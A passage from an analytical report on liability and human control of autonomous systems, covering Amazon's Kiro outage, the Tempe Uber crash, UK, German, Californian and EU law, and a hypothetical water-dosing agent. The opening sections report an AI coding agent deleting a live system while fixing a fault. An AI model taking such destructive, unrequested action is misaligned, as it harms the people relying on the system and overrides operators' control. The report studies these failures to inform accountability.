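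The claim of coincidence would be true if an engineer with the same access and the same problem had been just as likely to delete the system. Amazon could test this by comparing how often people and agents make destructive changes on similar tasks with similar permissions. Its statement that it has seen no evidence of a difference means little unless somebody has made that comparison. There is also reason to expect a difference, because someone who deletes a system by hand has decided to do so, while someone who asks an agent to fix a fault may not know that deletion is an option.

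"User error" is also vague about who the user was. An engineer may have started the agent, someone else may have set up the role, and a third person may have decided that agents could change live systems without a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to such systems, and says it did so because it tries to learn from every incident. The change shows that managers had a control available that they hadn't been using, though it isn't an admission of fault. It also suggests that the problem went beyond one person's carelessness, since a reminder to that person might otherwise have been enough.

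Amazon developed and deployed the agent, employed the engineer and investigated the outage. It also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't involve the agent. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and they may have had motives too. One of them called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Gizmodo reports that Amazon had been steering its engineers towards Kiro, though many preferred a competitor's tool.

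The Financial Times and Amazon even disagree about the number of incidents. The newspaper described at least two, the second involving another Amazon tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it also told reporters that the second incident hadn't affected a service that AWS customers use. Both of Amazon's statements can be true if something failed internally. Outsiders can't check because Amazon hasn't published its internal report.

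Responsibility and control match poorly here, as far as outsiders can tell. Amazon publicly blames a user, but managers or the team that built the agent controlled at least half of the conditions. The stakes were low this time, but blaming the user would matter much more if an agent with a badly configured role shut down a hospital's records or the pumps at a waterworks.

### How far case reports can be trusted

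A good investigation can establish facts that the people involved get wrong or would rather not mention. The Tempe investigators had the car's data, two video recordings, phone records and the tablet's log, and could show that Vasquez wasn't using the tablet when she said she was. They could also trace the weak points to decisions Uber made months earlier, such as removing the second operator to run more cars. A survey or simulator study couldn't have shown that.

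Accident reports are a poor guide to how often control fails, because they leave out the cases where it worked. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Suppose that operators on such a route had to step in for 1,000 pedestrians and succeeded 999 times. The accident file would contain only the one failure, and an analyst who had only the file might conclude that human supervision never works, when its success rate was 99.9%. The true success rate in Tempe is unknown and could have been much lower.

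Companies' own records can have the same gap. Uber documented a video check only when the check revealed a violation. The 18 operators it caught might have come from 20 checks or from 2,000, and those rates would call for very different responses.

Factors that have little to do with control also affect which incidents become public. Federal investigators were certain to examine the first case of a self-driving test car killing a pedestrian. The Kiro outage became news because four people spoke to a newspaper, and similar outages at other companies may have passed unnoticed. Court records are also incomplete, because cases that settle produce no verdict and a guilty plea leaves the evidence largely untested. Benavides v. Tesla may therefore be unusual only because it reached a jury.

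Hindsight makes failures look easier to prevent than they were. Uber tested its revised software on a simulation of the Tempe crash and found that the software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. By then the engineers knew which pedestrian it had to recognise. Simulating a hundred unfamiliar crossings would have been a harder test and a better guide to whether the software was safe.

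Some of these problems have practical remedies. A company that tests cars could count every takeover, including the successful ones, and every video check, including those that found nothing. Amazon could let an independent investigator see what the engineer asked Kiro to do, what the role allowed and whether Kiro requested approval before deleting anything.

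## How the law allocates responsibility as autonomy rises

The law determines who has to pay for an accident and who has committed a crime, so even a complete record of takeovers, permissions and approvals wouldn't settle either question. Lawmakers disagree about what should happen when a person hands control to a machine. Britain has decided to protect the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car, while California has barred defendants in lawsuits over AI systems from arguing that the system acted by itself.

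### Control in four kinds of liability

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares how control matters in four kinds of civil liability. The examples here apply those four kinds to the waterworks.

| Kind of liability | Role of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant could have foreseen the harm and prevented it by taking reasonable care | Engineers warn the utility about overdoses, and it still leaves out a cheap limiter |
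| Vicarious liability | An employer has effective control over how its employees work, so it answers for their mistakes | The utility pays because its operator slept through an alarm |
| Product liability | The maker answers for defects that arose while the product was in its control | The integrator sells a dosing product that ignores its own maximum dose |
| Strict liability | Control matters much less, because whoever runs a dangerous activity pays even after taking every precaution | The utility pays for a leak from a chlorine store that it had maintained perfectly |

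Negligence depends most directly on control, and it is difficult to prove if nobody can explain why an AI agent acted as it did. Strict liability does not require proof of negligence, and it gives a company a reason to take more care or give up a dangerous activity even when nobody could prove a specific mistake.

Vicarious liability covers the operator's mistakes, but it doesn't obviously cover the AI agent's, because the agent isn't a legal person and so can't be negligent.

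### How Britain authorises a self-driving car

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals mainly with regulation and criminal law. Under the Act, the government may authorise a car only if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the car must have a feature that lets it travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately.

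A car that relies on a watchful driver therefore fails the test. George McGee's Tesla would have failed because Autopilot required him to supervise it, and so would the Uber car in Tempe. The Act offers no new protection to people who supervise such cars, though the experiments suggest theirs is one of the hardest jobs.

A car can pass the test in some places and fail in others. The authorisation must state where and in what circumstances the feature may drive, how the user switches it on and off, and whether somebody must be in a position to take over.

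The government has to set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK's summary of its response to the draft principles, places this standard well above what the average driver achieves. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the London law firm Anthony Gold, goes further and places it above what the law requires of human drivers. The firm's claim seems doubtful, because the Act uses almost the same phrase for the care required of a person who takes over from the car.

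In Britain, each authorised car must also have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the test. The company must be competent, financially sound and of good repute. A public register will record its name, so anyone can look up who is responsible for a car. By contrast, Carlucci and colleagues couldn't find a named party for several of the controls at AI companies.

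### The user-in-charge and the transition demand

*Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) sets out the Act's criminal rules. A *user-in-charge* is someone in the car who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so because an authorised feature is driving. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so she isn't guilty if it runs a red light while she reads a book.

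For other purposes, the law still treats her as the driver. Her immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed. She is also responsible for unpaid tolls, and for illegal parking if she gets out and leaves the car there. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. She also commits an offence if she engages the feature when a careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state. Most of these exceptions concern things she can control while the car is driving.

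Some cars will need to hand the driving back. The Act calls the request a *transition demand* and sets out what should happen:

1. The car tells the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. She must be able to perceive the demand, and the government has to take account of users with disabilities.
2. The car keeps driving safely and legally during this period, and she keeps her immunity.
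3. The car gives a second signal when the period ends. From then on, she answers for the driving like any other driver, even if she hasn't touched the wheel.
4. If she still hasn't taken over, the car must deal with the situation safely. If an offence results from its failure to do so, she keeps her immunity.

If the user-in-charge sleeps through the demand to take control and the car stops in the fast lane, in breach of the requirement to deal with her failure safely, she isn't criminally liable for where it stopped. But she can be criminally liable if she wakes up, grabs the wheel and swerves into another car.

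The Act also protects someone who takes over too late to avoid the car's mistake. If the car is already speeding towards a queue of traffic when she takes the wheel, she isn't guilty of an offence that results from its speed, unless her own driving falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The Act requires only that the transition period be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and does not specify a length in seconds. Regulators should base the length on slow responses rather than the averages in Zhang and colleagues' review, which leave out drivers who never reacted.

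Someone who claims immunity as a user-in-charge has to prove that she was one and that the transition period hadn't ended. If she argues instead that the car failed to handle her lack of response, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The evidence will often be in the car's data, which the government may require companies to collect and share. A fair trial could depend on whether the companies do so.

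### What the company answers for

The Act doesn't transfer the user's offence to the manufacturer or software developer, although Interface describes that company as directly liable for offences resulting from how the car drives. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can require the company to prevent similar violations and to put right or compensate for any loss, inconvenience or annoyance to other road users. It can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. It can do any of this after a single violation, without proving that the company was careless.

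The company commits an offence if it gives the government false information about safety or withholds information it must provide. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A senior manager who consents to the false or missing information also commits an offence.

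A car with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. If the operator's breach of its own requirements wholly caused a traffic violation, the government can't order the self-driving entity to act over it. The word "wholly" in the Act could cause disputes. For example, if the Waymo school-bus incident had happened in Britain, with separate companies supplying the remote worker and the software, the software company might still have had to answer for it, because the car acted on the worker's wrong information.

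### What is in force so far

No one in Britain can yet use the immunity in the 2024 Act, because the government can't authorise a car until Parliament approves the safety principles. Consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). techUK expects the remaining consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its page on the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, and Anthony Gold expects the full regulations in late 2027.

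A permit scheme for driverless passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to UK users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless it is officially recognised as able to drive itself. Simmons & Simmons' list of protected terms doesn't include "Autopilot", but a separate offence in the Act covers marketing likely to make people think an unapproved car can drive itself.

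Uber and the AI company Wayve began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in self-driving taxis with a safety driver. If one of these taxis injures a pedestrian, the victim might be able to get compensation under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under that law, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

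But the 2018 Act applies only when no individual has to control or monitor the car. Anthony Gold argues that a safety driver's duties probably put these taxis outside the Act, so the pedestrian may have to prove that the driver was negligent or the car was defective. Although a safety driver may reduce the risk of a crash, having one may therefore make it harder for the pedestrian to get compensation.

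### Germany's fallback driver

Germany places more duties on a driver who must be ready to take over. Under section 1b of its Road Traffic Act, she may turn away from the traffic and the controls while an automated system drives, but she must stay alert enough to resume control. She must take over without delay when the system signals her to. She must also take over if she notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer apply.

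The second duty is the main difference from Britain. Suppose a system may operate only in clear weather, thick fog sets in, and the car fails to demand that the human take over. A British user-in-charge who hasn't tampered with the car keeps her immunity, while a German driver may have broken the law by failing to notice the fog and take over.

The German rule provides a second safeguard if the car fails to detect that it has reached its limits. But it depends on people noticing a problem while the law allows them to look at something else, and on Volvo's test track even drivers who were watching the road often failed to act. The British rule seems fairer to the driver, though it depends more on regulators checking that cars can detect when they should stop. The difference matters less to an injured pedestrian, since German law also makes the vehicle's keeper liable for injuries without proof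 of fault.

### Moving liability from users to developers

Interface proposes a similar shift for AI agents. Its five levels depend on how general an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can use. The user remains mostly liable for harm at the lowest levels, but at the highest, much more of the liability falls on developers, including both the companies that build the model and those that build software around it. Interface expects that an effective system would often hold these companies jointly responsible, so that a victim doesn't have to work out which of them made the mistake.

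The brief is inconsistent about where liability begins to shift from users to developers. Its summary puts Level 3 in the transition, while the main text groups it with the levels at which users are liable. A court would need a clearer answer, since many agents that plan their own work and ask for occasional approval could fall near this boundary.

Interface argues that the levels would help courts decide how much care to expect from each party. Strict liability might suit Level 5 agents, and perhaps some at Level 4. Developers would also have a reason to build approval steps and other controls, since these would lower their liability.

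That incentive could backfire if a developer adds an approval button mainly to leave the user liable, knowing that most users would press it even for a dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Interface partly addresses this by expecting developers to add safeguards where human oversight is likely to fall short. A court could go further and give a developer credit for an approval step only if there is evidence that it helps users catch errors.

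Interface itself warns about *moral hazard*, which arises when people take more risks because someone else will bear the consequences. If less control always meant less liability, users could deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly, believing they were "off the hook".

The waterworks shows how this could happen. Suppose an overdose would cost $3 million in compensation, and the utility would then withdraw the agent. On the earlier figures, a limiter would cut the chance of an overdose over three years from about 67% to 1%, which reduces the expected compensation by:

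(0.67 − 0.01) × $3 million = $1.98 million

If the limiter costs $300,000 and the utility is fully liable, the utility should buy one. If the utility pays only 10% of the compensation, it saves $198,000 and has no financial reason to buy the limiter. The developers would save the other $1.78 million, so they could refuse to sell the agent without a limiter, but they would need to know what safeguards the plant has.

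Interface concludes that neither side should escape liability completely. Users should still have to take care when they choose and oversee an agent. This matters more for agents than for cars, because no public authority has checked an agent and approved it for use.

### Laws that reject autonomy as an excuse

California passed AB 316 in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In civil claims over harm allegedly caused by AI, the law bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

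The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. They can also present evidence that somebody else was at fault, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*. The utility couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent chose the dose, but it could still argue that nobody had reason to expect the agent to misread the sensor's rinse, or that the integrator should have tested for it.

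AB 316 leaves room for responsibility to shift towards developers, as Interface proposes, because a user who can't blame the agent can still blame the company that built it. But the foreseeability argument could give some defendants much of the protection that the banned defence would have given them, especially if the agent's behaviour was hard to predict.

Data protection authorities have also rejected autonomy as an excuse, as Reed, Austria and colleagues explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch regulator replied that an organisation is responsible when it deploys such a system and uses its output.

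Under EU data protection law, an organisation that lets an AI system decide how to use personal data has itself decided how to use it. This reasoning is similar to the earlier argument about blame for deploying a system. Reed and colleagues think the organisation's duty is less absolute in practice than it looks. Regulators often publish guidance and are more lenient with organisations that follow it, so the real standard is closer to due diligence.

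Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive applies to products, including software, marketed from 9 December 2026. A maker can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the product was still within its control, for instance because it supplied the updates. The rinse overdose began with such an update, so the integrator couldn't defend itself just by showing that the version it sold was safe. A resident would still have to prove that the updated product was defective.

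### The EU's duties to build and staff human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components in the water supply, so an AI dosing agent would probably qualify.

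Article 26 covers deployers, such as the utility. Reed and colleagues identify five main duties: following the developer's instructions, providing competent human oversight, ensuring the quality of input data, monitoring the system and keeping logs, and suspending the system if risks emerge. They regard most of these as duties of care, but they consider the duty to suspend absolute.

The input-data duty fits the rinse example. The utility had scheduled the rinse, so it should at least have considered whether the false readings could mislead the agent. In practice, the duty to suspend would also require the utility to keep operators who can dose by hand, because the town still needs chlorinated water when the agent is off.

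These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Reed and colleagues worry that compliance will turn into box-ticking. An inspector can check that the utility trained its operator, but the training record doesn't show whether she would stop an overdose. Neither article sets a minimum success rate for the people who oversee a system.

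### When one party has the knowledge and another has the control

Reed and colleagues identify a more basic problem for regulators. Rules are usually based on the assumption that the organisation using a technology can predict and control its risks, but with AI agents, other companies have much of the knowledge and control.

| Party | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's limitations and known failures | How organisations will use the model |
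| Integrator | How it adapted the model, and something about its customers' industry | All the risks the developer found, and each customer's exact use |
| Utility | How it uses the agent and what an error could do | Problems that the other two have found |

The rinse overdose fits this pattern, since the integrator knew about the update and the utility knew about the rinse.

The utility could try to solve this through its contracts, but suppliers often keep technical details confidential. It also has to know what to ask for, and few water companies would think to ask how many minutes of readings an agent averages.

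Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the organisation using the AI. They also want regulators to consider what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. A milder option is official guidance on the information users should get from their suppliers. Microsoft funded the research, though the first proposal could give suppliers like Microsoft more duties.

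They also argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions isn't enough, and that the user must use technical means to limit what the agent can do. At the waterworks, this would mean a limiter on the pump.

Regulation can also discourage an organisation from finding out about risks, because careful monitoring produces evidence that the organisation knew about a problem. If it barely monitors, it can claim ignorance. For example, if the utility runs drills and finds that its operators miss three overdoses in ten, a resident's lawyer could later use the result against it. Regulators could reduce the incentive to skip drills by making them compulsory, so that a utility with no results would have broken a rule.

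### Who pays for an overdose

Suppose a resident falls ill after an overdose and wants compensation. The table compares a negligence claim in California with an insurance scheme modelled on Britain's 2018 Act. That Act covers only vehicles, but Interface suggests similar insurance for AI agents.

| What went wrong | Negligence claim in California | Insurance scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The operator slept through an alarm with an hour to spare | The utility probably pays for its employee's mistake | The utility's insurer pays |
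| The utility knew the risk and refused to buy a cheap limiter | The utility | The utility's insurer pays |
| An update made the agent misread the sensor's rinse | The integrator, the utility or both, depending on what each should have foreseen | The insurer pays and may recover money from the integrator |
| The agent failed in a way no reasonable test would have revealed | Possibly nobody | The insurer pays and probably bears the loss |

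AB 316 stops the defendants from blaming the agent's autonomy in any of these cases. It doesn't help the resident much in the last one, where they can truthfully say that the harm was unforeseeable. A product liability claim might be another way for her to get compensation. Under the insurance scheme, she gets paid without having to show that anyone was careless.

The utility would pay the premiums and would probably pass the cost on in water bills. But the premiums could reduce moral hazard. With the figures used earlier, the insurer would expect to pay about $2 million over three years without a limiter and about $30,000 with one. If the insurer based its premiums on those expected payments, installing a $300,000 limiter would save the utility far more than it cost.

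However, a direct copy of the 2018 Act wouldn't work at the waterworks. The Act excludes vehicles that somebody has to monitor, and the duty operator has to monitor the agent. The resident would be in the same position as a pedestrian hit by a London taxi with a safety driver. To protect her, the scheme would have to pay whether or not a person was supposed to be monitoring the agent.
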